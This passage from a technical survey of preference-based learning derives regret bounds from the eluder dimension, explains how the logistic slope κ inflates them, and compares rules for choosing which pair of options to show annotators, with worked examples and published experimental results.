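Σ_{s<t} (Δ_r(z_s) − Δ_r′(z_s))² ≤ G.

Russo and Van Roy use least-squares sets of squared radius β, for which G = 4β. They bound the number of rounds in which the chosen pair's width can exceed α.

**Step 1.** If the width of z_t exceeds α, two surviving candidates disagree by more than α there. By the definition of α-dependence, their total squared disagreement exceeds α² on any group of earlier pairs on which z_t is α-dependent. Over K disjoint groups of this kind, it exceeds Kα². This total cannot exceed G, so K < G/α².

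**Step 2.** We start with K empty bins and go through the wide pairs in order, putting each pair into a bin whose contents it is α-independent of, if there is one. No bin can hold more than d_E pairs, so the K bins hold at most K·d_E in total. Among any K·d_E + 1 wide pairs, at least one is therefore α-dependent on each of K separate groups of earlier pairs.

**Step 3.** Step 1 limits K to less than G/α², so the number of wide rounds is at most

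(G/α² + 1) · d_E(α).

With G = 40 and a dimension of 10, the width can exceed 0.5 in at most 1,610 rounds and 0.25 in at most 6,410. These rounds need not come first, because a learner may compare familiar pairs for a long time before it meets an unfamiliar one.

**Step 4.** Sort the widths from largest to smallest and write d_E for the dimension at scale 1/T. Widths below 1/T add at most 1 in total. By Step 3, any larger width in position k > d_E is at most √(G·d_E/(k − d_E)). The first d_E widths are at most 4B each, because a reward difference lies between −2B and 2B. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T,

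Σ_t ω_t(a_t, b_t) ≤ 1 + 4B·d_E + 2√(G·d_E·T).

For G = 4β the last term is 4√(d_E·β·T). The average width falls like 1/√T, provided that the dimension and the radius grow slowly.

### Regret and the final policy

The sum of widths limits regret only if the learner chooses pairs sensibly. When it sees scores, it can choose the option whose reward is highest under the most favourable surviving candidate. The true reward of the best option is no higher than that value, so the regret is at most the width at the chosen option. With comparisons, the selection rule must keep the average regret of the two options below a constant times their pair width. The rule of Ben Yahmed and colleagues does so with a constant of 1, as the next section explains. For such a rule,

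R_T ≤ 1 + 4B·d_E + 2√(G·d_E·T)

whenever the confidence sets contain the truth. Setting δ = 1/T makes a failure cost at most 2B in expected regret, since no round costs more than 2B.

Dividing by T bounds the expected suboptimality gap of the policy that the learner returns by the random-round method described earlier. Once T is large enough for the smaller terms not to matter, the gap is at most ε if

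T ≥ 4G·d_E/ε².

For linear rewards, both G and d_E grow in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

### Where κ enters

The log-loss sets control errors in predicted answers, but the argument above needs G, which concerns errors in reward. The logistic curve links the two. With the radius of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the total expected excess loss of every surviving candidate is at most 4β, with high probability. On each pair this excess is at least 1/(2κ) times the squared error in the reward difference, so every surviving candidate satisfies

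Σ_s (Δ_r(z_s) − Δ_r*(z_s))² ≤ 8κβ.

By the triangle inequality, two such candidates can be twice as far from each other as from the truth, so G = 32κβ. The regret bound gains a factor of √κ, and the number of comparisons needed becomes 128κβ·d_E/ε². κ is about 9.5 for rewards between −1 and 1 and about 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. With the same β and dimension, the wider range makes the bound on the number of comparisons over 2,000 times larger.

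Squared loss on the win probabilities makes this worse. An error in win probability may be κ times smaller than the corresponding error in reward, so G becomes 4κ²β and the regret bound includes a factor of κ. The bound in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also includes a full factor of κ, although the paper uses log loss. Its algorithm compares each new trajectory with one fixed trajectory. For trajectories of H steps, the algorithm's regret from learning rewards is of order Hκ√(d_E·β·T), and the number of comparisons needed is proportional to H²κ²/ε².

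Their bound uses the dimension of a slightly larger class, which also includes every reward function shifted by a constant. The shift is needed because the learner never observes the reward of the fixed trajectory. For linear rewards, it barely changes the dimension. For general classes, the only bound Wang and colleagues have on the larger class's dimension is of order H·d_E^1.5/α, which can be much larger than the original dimension.

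Together, these constants make the bound large. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 2 per round whatever the learner does. With ten features, the bound does not improve on that limit until roughly 70 million comparisons, even using the smaller covering-number radius from the previous section, which favours the bound. The result shows how regret grows with the number of features, the reward range and the number of rounds, but it is too loose for setting an annotation budget.

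Bakhtiari et al. and Ben Yahmed et al. define localized and locally sensitive versions of the eluder dimension to avoid the factor of κ. A later section covers these versions.

### Preferences over trajectories

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the first regret bound of this kind for preferences over trajectories with general function classes. Earlier results, including that of Pacchiano and colleagues, applied to problems with small, finite sets of states and actions. As in Pacchiano and colleagues' work, the learner receives one comparison of two trajectories per episode, and there are K episodes of H steps each.

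Chen and colleagues do not assume that trajectories have rewards. Their preference class can contain any functions f(τ, τ′) with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy f(τ, τ′) + f(τ′, τ) = 1. They do assume that some policy beats or ties every other, and they measure regret against it in win probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy, called the von Neumann winner, always exists because it may be random.

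The learner also doesn't know the dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is given a state and action. Preferences and dynamics have separate eluder dimensions. The preference dimension, d_T, concerns pairs of trajectories, and the dynamics dimension, d_P, concerns predictions of the average value of some function of the next state. A learner that sees rewards can fit the dynamics by predicting the estimated value of the next state. Without rewards it has no such estimates, so Chen and colleagues use the function whose predicted average differs most across the dynamics models still in the confidence set.

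In each episode their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, does the following.

1. It fits the preference function and the dynamics by least squares, and builds a confidence set around each fit.
2. It keeps every policy that might still be unbeaten. Against each rival, the policy's estimated chance of winning, plus bonuses for uncertainty about preferences and dynamics, must be at least one half.
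3. From these policies it picks the two whose comparison has the largest total uncertainty, runs each once and asks which trajectory was better.

Step 2 limits the regret of each episode to a multiple of the bonuses, and the width-sum argument limits the bonuses. Up to logarithmic factors, total regret is at most

√(d_P · H · K · log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_T · K · log(N_T/δ)),

where N_P and N_T are the covering numbers of the two classes. Each term has the form √(dimension × β × rounds). In a problem with known dynamics, only the second term remains. Writing a response with a language model is such a problem, since the next state is just the text so far with one more token.

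When preferences and dynamics are both linear, d_T and d_P count features, and the bound becomes d_P√(HK) + d_T√K. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d_P√K + d_T√K, so the upper bound is within a factor of √H of the best possible. They derive the lower bound from a problem in which the learner sees a noisy score of 0 or 1 for each trajectory. Any preference algorithm can solve that problem if the learner turns each pair of scores into a comparison, which the higher score wins and a coin toss decides if they tie. Known lower bounds for learning from such scores therefore also apply to learning from preferences.

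The bound has no explicit κ because the function class and the regret are both expressed in win probabilities. But for Bradley–Terry preferences with linear rewards, the eluder dimension can itself depend on κ. Russo and Van Roy's bound on the dimension for curved functions of a linear score grows with r², where r is the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. For the logistic curve r = κ/4, so r² is about 6 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 30 million when they lie between −5 and 5. The algorithm is also hard to run, because step 2 compares every policy with every other and a policy may depend on the whole history. Chen and colleagues leave finding an efficient version as an open problem.

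### Linear, kernel and other classes

A kernel class may have infinitely many features, so the information gain γ_T from the previous section replaces the number of features. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the eluder dimension and the information gain are equivalent for such classes. Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain a matching upper bound for their version of the dimension on pairs. Since the log covering number is also of order γ_T, the sum of widths is of order γ_T√T. The table omits constants, κ and, in the last column, logarithms.

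| Class | Eluder dimension | Log covering number | Sum of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| n options, at most one good, against a known one | n | log n | √(nT) |
| Linear rewards, d features | d log T | d log T | d√T |
| Kernel, information gain γ_T | γ_T | γ_T | γ_T√T |
| Win probabilities σ(θ·z), slope ratio r | r²d log T | d log T | r·d√T |

For the Matérn kernel in the previous section's example, regret grows roughly like T^(11/14), and halving the suboptimality gap takes about 25 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a linear class.

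The eluder dimension can also be small for function classes that take many features to describe. A parity function takes a string of d signs and returns the product of the signs at a fixed set of positions. Li and colleagues show that the class of all parities has an eluder dimension of at most d, because parities are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2. But writing them as increasing functions of a linear score requires at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is more than 1,000 when d is 20.

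### The objection from neural networks

Neural networks, the class practitioners most want to use, can have very large eluder dimensions. Dong, Yang and Ma (*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) and Li and colleagues independently proved this for networks with a single ReLU unit, which computes max(0, θ·x + b).

Li and colleagues give a short proof. Choose a set of directions u of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − α. For each direction, take the function

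f_u(x) = max(0, u·x − (1 − α)).

This function equals α at u and zero at every other direction in the set. The class therefore includes the problem of finding one good option among many, with one option per direction. The sphere has room for at least (1/(2α))^(d/2) such directions. With 20 inputs and α = 0.05, that is at least ten billion options, although a ReLU unit on 20 inputs has only 21 parameters. The covering number stays modest, so the confidence radius does not reflect this difficulty.

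The regret bound is useless for this class. It uses the eluder dimension at a scale of about 1/T, and *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the dimension is then at least of order T^(d−1). With two or more inputs (d ≥ 2), the bound of √(d_E·T) therefore grows at least as fast as T.

Dong and colleagues show that a large eluder dimension can reflect real difficulty in learning the class, not just a weakness of the proof. Even with noiseless scores, any algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) samples to find a near-best option for these units. In one of their examples, the reward is max(0, θ·x − 0.9) for directions x of length 1. With 20 inputs, fewer than one direction in ten million gets any reward, and the rest reveal almost nothing about where the rewarded ones are. Comparisons carry less information than scores,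 so they cannot make the search easier.

Another example from Dong and colleagues is more damaging to optimistic exploration itself. The true reward is linear, so a learner with a linear class would find the best option quickly. But if the learner's class consists of two-layer networks, an optimistic algorithm takes exponentially long, even with the tightest possible confidence sets. Some network still in the confidence set always has a spike of high reward in a direction the learner has not tried, so the learner keeps testing spikes that don't exist, and each try rules out only a tiny fraction of them.

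### Other measures and other aims

Several researchers have looked for smaller measures. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes a dimension that never exceeds the eluder dimension. Li and colleagues also study the star number, which requires each pair to be independent of all the others, not only the earlier ones. For threshold functions on n points, the star number can be 2 while the eluder dimension is n. The star number doesn't help with ReLU units, because the directions in the proof above are independent in any order. Li and colleagues mention the decision-estimation coefficient as an alternative. A small coefficient is both necessary and sufficient for efficient interactive learning. No measure with that property can be small for a class that every algorithm needs exponentially many samples to learn.

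Better measures and algorithms do help when the class is learnable but optimism is the obstacle. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a different algorithm improves on the eluder bound for a single ReLU neuron. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) obtains regret of order √T for networks with one ReLU layer, using an algorithm built for that structure. The lower bound of Dong and colleagues still holds for units that can hide a spike, so these guarantees must either exclude such units or have constants large enough to account for searching for the spike.

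Dong and colleagues recommend the more modest aim of finding a local maximum, an option that no small change would improve. For two-layer networks, their algorithm's regret relative to the worst approximate local maximum grows like T^(3/4) and does not depend on the number of inputs. However, the algorithm relies on noiseless scores. They also prove that with noisy scores the number of samples must sometimes grow with the number of inputs, even for a linear reward, so the result does not carry over to one-bit answers.

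Coverage coefficients account for the learner's starting point by measuring how much more often a good policy chooses an option than some policy the learner can already sample from. Suppose only one option in ten billion is good, but the learner starts from a model that already produces it one time in ten. The ratio is then at most 10, and the learner will find the option after about ten samples, however many others the class allows. Assuming a small coefficient is much more reasonable for a pretrained language model than for a learner that starts from nothing, and a later section uses this assumption to analyse the algorithm XPO. The coefficient doesn't help when the starting model almost never produces the good option, because it is then about as large as the number of samples needed to find that option.

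## Rules for choosing which two options to compare

The regret bounds in the previous section require a selection rule that keeps the average regret of the two options below a constant times their pair width. A good rule chooses options that are likely to be good and avoids pairs on which the surviving candidates already agree. The rules below differ mainly in how they pick the reference option.

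One example illustrates most of these rules. The best-fitting reward function r̂ gives options A, B and C the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The pair widths are 0.3 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C. A greedy learner compares A with itself and learns nothing from the answer, so it repeats the same comparison in every later round. But judging by the widths alone, B could be better than A by up to 0.2, and C could be better than A by up to 0.3.

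That last step uses the fact that the true difference between any two options is within ω of the fitted difference, because both r̂ and the true function r* are in the confidence set. Most of the proofs below rely on the same fact.

### A fixed reference option

The simplest approach is to compare everything with one option a₀. An optimistic learner picks the option a and the surviving candidate r that make r(a) − r(a₀) as large as possible. It could have picked a* and r*, so r*(a*) − r*(a₀) is at most r(a) − r(a₀). Subtracting r*(a) − r*(a₀) from both sides gives

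r*(a*) − r*(a) ≤ [r(a) − r(a₀)] − [r*(a) − r*(a₀)] ≤ ω(a, a₀).

This bounds the regret of a but not of a₀. If a₀ is poor, average regret grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. A fixed reference option therefore suits paid annotators better than live users.

Wang and colleagues' interface uses a fixed reference option to turn preferences into scores, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm designed for scores can run on preferences.

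1. The learner runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as the reference option.
2. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory τ, the interface computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every surviving candidate. If the values lie within 2ε₀ of each other, it returns one of them and asks nobody.
3. Otherwise people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface returns the reward difference that would produce the observed share of wins. If τ wins 73 percent of the time, for example, the label is about 1.
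4. The interface drops every candidate whose total squared error on the labels so far exceeds ε₀²/4.

The eluder dimension limits how often step 3 can happen. When it does, two surviving candidates differ by at least 2ε₀ on τ, so at least one of them is off by about ε₀ or more. That candidate passed step 4, so it is close to the labels of all previously compared trajectories. If m is large enough, those labels are close to the truth, so τ is ε₀-independent of the earlier trajectories. There can be at most d such trajectories, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class with constant shifts added.

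Each label must be accurate to about ε₀/(4√d). Where the logistic curve is flattest, an error in the win rate becomes an error κ times larger in the reward, so m has to be of order κ²d/ε₀². The total number of comparisons is therefore of order

κ²d²/ε₀², up to logarithms.

With d = 10, κ = 9.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, this comes to about 900,000, ignoring constant factors. The method's main advantage is that this number doesn't depend on how many episodes the reinforcement learning algorithm runs. Asking people about every trajectory would make their workload grow with the length of training.

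The tolerance ε₀ depends on how much reward error the algorithm can tolerate. Suppose people compare single state–action pairs, of which there are n, and episodes last H steps. Wang and colleagues show that a standard algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the best using order H³n/ε² episodes and κ²H²n²/ε² comparisons. They also show how to make any algorithm tolerate small errors by replacing each reward with a random choice between two extreme values, with the same mean. Slightly wrong rewards then change only the odds of the two values, which has little effect on the probability of any outcome over a whole run.

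The same paper's second algorithm, whose regret bound appeared in the previous section, applies the optimistic rule above in every episode, with τ₀ as the reference option. For preferences over trajectories, the number of comparisons then scales linearly rather than cubically with the eluder dimension, but it also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

Turning win rates into scores requires the right link function, the curve that converts reward differences into probabilities. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, the first of three outcomes beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another increasing curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose the learner must choose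 between the second outcome for certain, which is worth 0 under both curves, and a gamble that yields the first outcome with probability 0.61 and the third otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.024 with the first set of rewards and +0.005 with the second, so the best choice depends on which curve is right. No number of comparisons among these three outcomes can show which one is.

### The learner's own choices as reference options

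The regret of a fixed reference option a₀ does not shrink as the learner gathers data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, replace a₀ with a_{t−1}, the option that the learner chose in the previous round. The learner picks a_t by the optimistic rule with this new reference, so the regret of a_t is at most ω_t(a_t, a_{t−1}).

This also takes care of the reference option's regret. Every option the learner picks appears in two consecutive rounds, first as the new option and then as the reference option, and average regret counts half of its regret each time. Over T rounds, therefore,

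R_T ≤ Σ_t ω_t(a_t, a_{t−1}) + half the regret of the very first reference option.

The width-sum argument then applies as before. Xu and colleagues' own regret bound is looser by the factor of T^(1/4) mentioned earlier, but this inequality suggests that the selection rule is not the cause. Pásztor and colleagues note that the rule is the same as that of MultiSBM (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) and that only the confidence sets differ. Doubler, from the same 2014 paper, draws its reference option from a longer stretch of the learner's recent choices.

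The learner can also draw the reference option from its current strategy. REX3 (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) keeps a weight for each of K options and draws both options independently from the distribution that the weights define. After each answer, it raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's. The reference option's average reward is the same whichever option it is compared with, so if win probabilities are linear in the reward difference, the answers behave like noisy scores with a constant subtracted. The constant doesn't affect which option looks best. REX3 has regret of order √(KT log K) even if an adversary chooses the rewards, but it learns about each option separately, so it can't use a function class to generalise.

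### A leader and an optimistic follower

A learner can also choose its reference option in response to the first one. The first option, the leader, is the one with the highest estimated reward. The follower is the option b that maximises

r̂(b) + ω(a, b),

which favours options that look good and whose difference from the leader is uncertain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe the method of Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) for linear rewards in these terms. In the example, A leads. As followers, A, B and C score 1.0, 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so the learner compares A with C.

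The regret bound takes two lines. The follower b scores at least as high as a* would, so r̂(a*) + ω(a, a*) ≤ r̂(b) + ω(a, b), and hence

regret of a ≤ r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + ω(a, a*) ≤ ω(a, b) − [r̂(a) − r̂(b)].

The regret of b exceeds that of a by r*(a) − r*(b), which is at most r̂(a) − r̂(b) + ω(a, b). Adding the two regrets and halving gives

average regret ≤ 1.5 ω(a, b) − ½[r̂(a) − r̂(b)].

The bracket is never negative when the leader has the highest estimate, so average regret is at most 1.5 times the width.

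MaxMinLCB, the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues, chooses the leader more carefully by treating the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first knowing how the other will respond. For each pair, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that a beats b. For each possible leader a, the follower is the option b that minimizes this bound, and the algorithm chooses the leader whose minimum is highest. If the rewards were known, both players would pick the best option and the value of the game would be one half. With uncertain rewards, the value cannot exceed one half because the follower can always copy the leader.

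In units of reward, the lower bound is r̂(a) − r̂(b) − ω(a, b). Minimising it over b is the same as maximising r̂(b) + ω(a, b), so the follower is chosen as in the simpler rule, and only the choice of leader can differ. In the example, the worst cases for A, B and C are −0.3, −0.6 and −1.8, so A leads and C follows, as before. If the widths were instead 1.6 for the pair A and C and 1.3 for the pair B and C, the worst cases would be −0.9 for A and −0.7 for B, and B would lead despite its lower estimate.

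The proof above hardly depends on how the learner chooses the leader. It only requires the leader a to be a plausible winner, meaning that r̂(a) − r̂(b) + ω(a, b) is at least zero for every b. The bracket is then at least −ω(a, b), and average regret is at most 2ω(a, b). Experiments are therefore needed to show whether MaxMinLCB's choice of leader is better than others.

### The widest pair among plausible winners

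Saha's algorithm keeps all the plausible winners and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. Within this group it pays no attention to estimated reward. The best option always belongs to the group, because the fitted difference r̂(a*) − r̂(b) can fall below the true one by at most ω(a*, b), and the true one is never negative. For any other plausible winner a,

regret of a ≤ r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + ω(a*, a) ≤ 2ω(a*, a).

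The learner offers the widest pair in the group, (a, b), so the regret of each option, and therefore their average regret, is at most twice that pair's width, 2ω(a, b).

In the example, all three options are plausible winners, and the learner compares B with C, the pair with the largest width. If the width for A and C fell to 0.6, C would no longer be a plausible winner, because 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.6 is negative. The learner would then compare A with B.

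### Two posterior samples

The rules so far need explicit widths. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses randomness instead. The learner keeps a posterior distribution over reward functions, draws two of them independently, finds the best policy under each and compares the results. If the posterior is spread out, the two policies often differ, so the comparison is informative.

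The first candidate from earlier sections gives a, b and c rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 0 and 2. If their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the learner compares a with itself in 64 percent of rounds, c with itself in 4 percent, and a with c in the remaining 32 percent. It never compares a with b, the pair on which both candidates agree, but it wastes about two-thirds of its rounds comparing an option with itself.

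Posterior sampling has a per-round bound as well, though only on average over the prior. Suppose nature drew r* from the prior. Given the answers so far, r* and the first sample r₁ then have the same distribution. The second option b comes from a separate sample, so r*(a*) − r*(b) and r₁(a) − r₁(b) have the same expected value. Therefore

expected regret of a = E{ [r₁(a) − r₁(b)] − [r*(a) − r*(b)] } ≤ E[ω(a, b)],

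apart from the small chance that r₁ or r* lies outside the confidence set. By symmetry, the same bound holds for b.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) gives more posterior weight to reward functions whose maximum reward is high. This gives a regret bound that holds for every true reward function in a linear class, rather than only on average over a prior. The bound is of order κd√T for d features, the same order as the bounds of Saha and of Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier.

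### GINOP: choosing both options together

GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, has no leader. It offers the pair that maximises

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b).

The scores in the example are as follows.

| Pair | Estimated rewards | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A and B | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| A and C | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

GINOP therefore compares B with C, leaving out the option with the highest estimate. This pair's total estimated reward is 0.1 lower than that of A and C, but its width is 0.2 greater.

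To bound the average regret, start with the regrets of both options:

2 × average regret = [r*(a*) − r*(a)] + [r*(a*) − r*(b)]
≤ [r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + ω(a*, a)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(b) + ω(a*, b)].

The learner doesn't know a*, so the terms that involve it have to go. GINOP could have offered a* with b, or a* with a. The chosen pair scores at least as high as either, which gives

r̂(a*) − r̂(a) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, b),
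r̂(a*) − r̂(b) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, a).

Substituting both into the first bound cancels every width that involves a*. What remains is 2ω(a, b), so

average regret ≤ ω(a, b).

The inequality for each of the options a and b cancels a width in the bound on the other's regret. The regret of one option alone can therefore exceed ω(a, b), but by the triangle inequality for widths it is at most 2ω(a, b).

The bound also shows when GINOP stops exploring. An option paired with itself has width zero, so if the confidence set contains the truth, GINOP offers such a pair only when that option is the best one. In the example, GINOP would switch to offering A twice once each pair's width had fallen to the estimated reward lost by offering that pair instead: 0.1 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. The greedy learner offers A twice from the start, without this assurance that A is best.

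### SI-CDB: two errors on the pair compared

SI-CDB, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, returns to a greedy first option. Let r₁ be the best fit and a its best option. The algorithm then chooses a reference option b and a surviving candidate r₂ together, by maximising over b and r

2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

These coefficients look arbitrary, but the expression equals

r₁(b) + 2{ [r₁(a) − r₁(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)] } − 2r₁(a).

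The first term favours reference options with high estimated reward. The middle term favours those whose reward relative to a is much higher under some surviving candidate than under r₁. The last term is the same for every b and r.

Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ* for the difference between a and b under r₁, r₂ and r*. The algorithm could have chosen a* and r*, so

2r*(a*) − r₁(a*) − 2r*(a) ≤ 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

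Solving for 2r*(a*) and subtracting r*(a) + r*(b) gives

2 × average regret ≤ r₁(a*) − r₁(b) − 2Δ₂ + Δ*.

Because a is the best option under r₁, r₁(a*) is at most r₁(a), and a* disappears from the bound:

2 × average regret ≤ Δ₁ − 2Δ₂ + Δ* = (Δ₁ − Δ*) + 2(Δ* − Δ₂) ≤ |Δ₁ − Δ*| + 2|Δ₂ − Δ*|.

The coefficients 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero, so the right-hand side contains only errors. Each error is at most ω(a, b), so average regret is at most 1.5 times the width, as for the leader and follower. But the two errors are more informative than the width, because they belong to particular functions that fit the past answers and they concern the pair that the person compares. The next section uses this to keep κ out of the leading term of SI-CDB's regret bound.

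If the confidence set is symmetric around r₁, the largest favourable error is half the width, so SI-CDB's score for b is r₁(b) + ω(a, b), the follower's score described earlier. Zhang and colleagues connect the two scores for linear rewards, where replacing the log-loss set with an ellipsoid gives the second-option rule of Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier. In the example, SI-CDB with a symmetric set would compare A with C.

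SI-CDB can choose a different pair from GINOP if the set is lopsided. Suppose A has beaten C almost every time, and the difference between them ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 across the surviving candidates, with a best fit of 0.7. The width is still 1.0, but the difference under the candidate most favourable to C is only 0.2 below the best fit. C now scores 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, B still scores 1.2, and SI-CDB compares A with B. GINOP uses only the width, so its scores don't change and it still compares B with C.

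Both rules can choose an option that no surviving candidate ranks highest. In the symmetric case, the difference between A and C lies between 0.2 and 1.2, so C is worse than A under every surviving candidate, yet both algorithms choose C. A learner could remove all such options before choosing. Both proofs would still hold, because a* would never be removed.

The next table lists the bounds. The constant in each bound multiplies the width of the pair that its rule picks, so a smaller constant does not by itself mean less regret.

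| Rule | Bound on average regret | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | A and A |
| Fixed reference option | none (the new option's regret is at most ω) | depends on the reference option |
| Previous choice as reference option | ω, after summing over rounds | depends on the previous choice |
| Greedy leader, optimistic follower | 1.5ω | A and C |
| MaxMinLCB, in units of reward | 2ω | A and C |
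| Widest plausible pair | 2ω | B and C |
| Two posterior samples | ω, on average over the prior | random |
| GINOP | ω | B and C |
| SI-CDB, symmetric set | 1.5ω | A and C |

### Experiments

Pásztor and colleagues tested the rules most directly, because they gave every algorithm the same confidence sets. They used seven standard test functions, each on a grid of 100 points, and a set of Yelp restaurant reviews. They described each of 275 restaurants by 32 numbers computed from its reviews, and filled in the ratings that the 20 users had not given. They ran each algorithm for 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table gives total regret in win probabilities, which can be at most 1,000. RUCB (Zoghi and colleagues, 2014) picks a random plausible winner as its reference option, and IDS (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) pairs the option with the highest estimate with an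 informative second one. MaxInP is Saha's widest-pair rule.

| Problem | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | RUCB | IDS | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 | 89 | 101 | 163 | 340 |
| Matyas | 125 | 106 | 106 | 128 | 136 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 | 25 | 58 | 58 | 109 |
| Ackley | 56 | 65 | 84 | 111 | 120 |
| Eggholder | 113 | 134 | 213 | 141 | 230 |
| Hoelder | 141 | 136 | 200 | 132 | 204 |
| Michalewicz | 138 | 155 | 269 | 188 | 260 |
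| Yelp | 175 | 199 | 214 | 255 | 409 |

MaxMinLCB had the lowest regret on four of the eight problems, including three of the harder functions with many local peaks. MultiSBM, which reuses its last choice, was best or tied for best on the three smoother functions and close behind on most of the others. Several gaps are within the noise; on Branin, for example, MaxMinLCB and MultiSBM both have standard errors of 13. The clearest result is the high regret of MaxInP, which chooses among plausible winners without regard to their estimated reward. These figures measure regret during learning, so they don't show whether MaxInP's extra exploration led to a better final choice.

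Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP to algorithms designed for each type of reward, on problems with 30 options, with 2,000 rounds and 20 trials.

| Reward | Problem | Algorithms compared with GINOP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 15 or 20 features | MaxInP; CoLSTIM (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier); FGTS.CDB (Li, Zhao and Gu) |
| Kernel | Ackley function on a line from −5 to 5 | POP-BO (Xu and colleagues); MaxMinLCB; MR-LPF |
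| Cosine | cos(3θ·x), 10 features | NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, which fit neural networks |

GINOP had the lowest regret curve in the linear and cosine tests. In the kernel test, it clearly beat POP-BO and MaxMinLCB but nearly tied with MR-LPF, an algorithm by Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) that works in phases and picks its pairs from a set of plausible winners. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute GINOP's advantage to its handling of κ. Apart from MR-LPF, the other algorithms build κ into their exploration bonuses, so they explore far more than they need to. In the linear test, where the weights have length at most 2, κ can be as large as 57.

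The near tie supports that explanation, because MR-LPF avoids κ but doesn't choose its two options jointly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether joint selection itself helps, since the algorithms also differed in their confidence sets. An experiment like that of Pásztor and colleagues, with every rule using GINOP's widths, would separate the two effects.

The cosine test is the hardest to interpret because the paper doesn't state which function class GINOP fitted. Only the competing algorithms used neural networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units each. If GINOP's class suited a cosine better than the networks did, that alone could explain the result. SI-CDB has no published experiments.

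### Which rules can be computed

All these rules are practical for linear and kernel rewards with a short list of options, because the widths have explicit formulas and the learner can score every pair. With 30 options there are 465 pairs, counting each option with itself, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with an Apple M1 chip. With 1,000 options, the learner has to score about 500,000 pairs in every round. Rules that choose one option first (a fixed reference option, the last choice or a greedy leader) reduce this to 1,000 pairs.

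On a continuous domain, the learner has to search for the best pair. GINOP searches over both options at once, which doubles the number of dimensions. MaxMinLCB has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Such nested problems are NP-hard even when all the functions are linear, although good approximate methods exist. MaxMinLCB's theory also restricts both options to the set of plausible winners, which is hard to compute on a large domain. Pásztor and colleagues dropped this restriction in their experiments and conjecture that similar guarantees would hold without it.

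General function classes are much harder because there is no formula for the width, so computing each one requires a search through the confidence set. GINOP has to do this for every pair it considers, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work. The interface of Wang and colleagues needs the width only for the pair of τ and τ₀, but computing it still requires the same search each time.

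SI-CDB needs only one extra function per round, which it chooses together with the reference option. Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximate method for neural networks. The learner computes r₁ by taking a few gradient steps from the previous round's network. It then starts r₂ at r₁ and alternates between changing r₂ to raise the objective and picking the best b for the current r₂. The changes to r₂ include a penalty for fitting the past answers too badly. After each update, the learner checks that r₂ is still in the confidence set and steps back if it is not. The regret bound assumes exact optimisation, so it does not cover this method. If the search does not find the most favourable candidate, r₂ may be less optimistic than r*, and the first inequality in the proof can fail.

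## Why lopsided comparisons teach little, and what that costs

The rules in the previous section keep regret below a multiple of the pair width, so regret falls only as fast as the widths of the chosen pairs. Those widths shrink very slowly when one option in a pair almost always wins.

Suppose a beats b 99 percent of the time, and a rival candidate predicts 99.9 percent. The reward differences behind these probabilities are log 99 ≈ 4.6 and log 999 ≈ 6.9, so the rival is wrong by 2.3 units. Its expected excess log loss per comparison is

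0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) ≈ 0.0141 nats.

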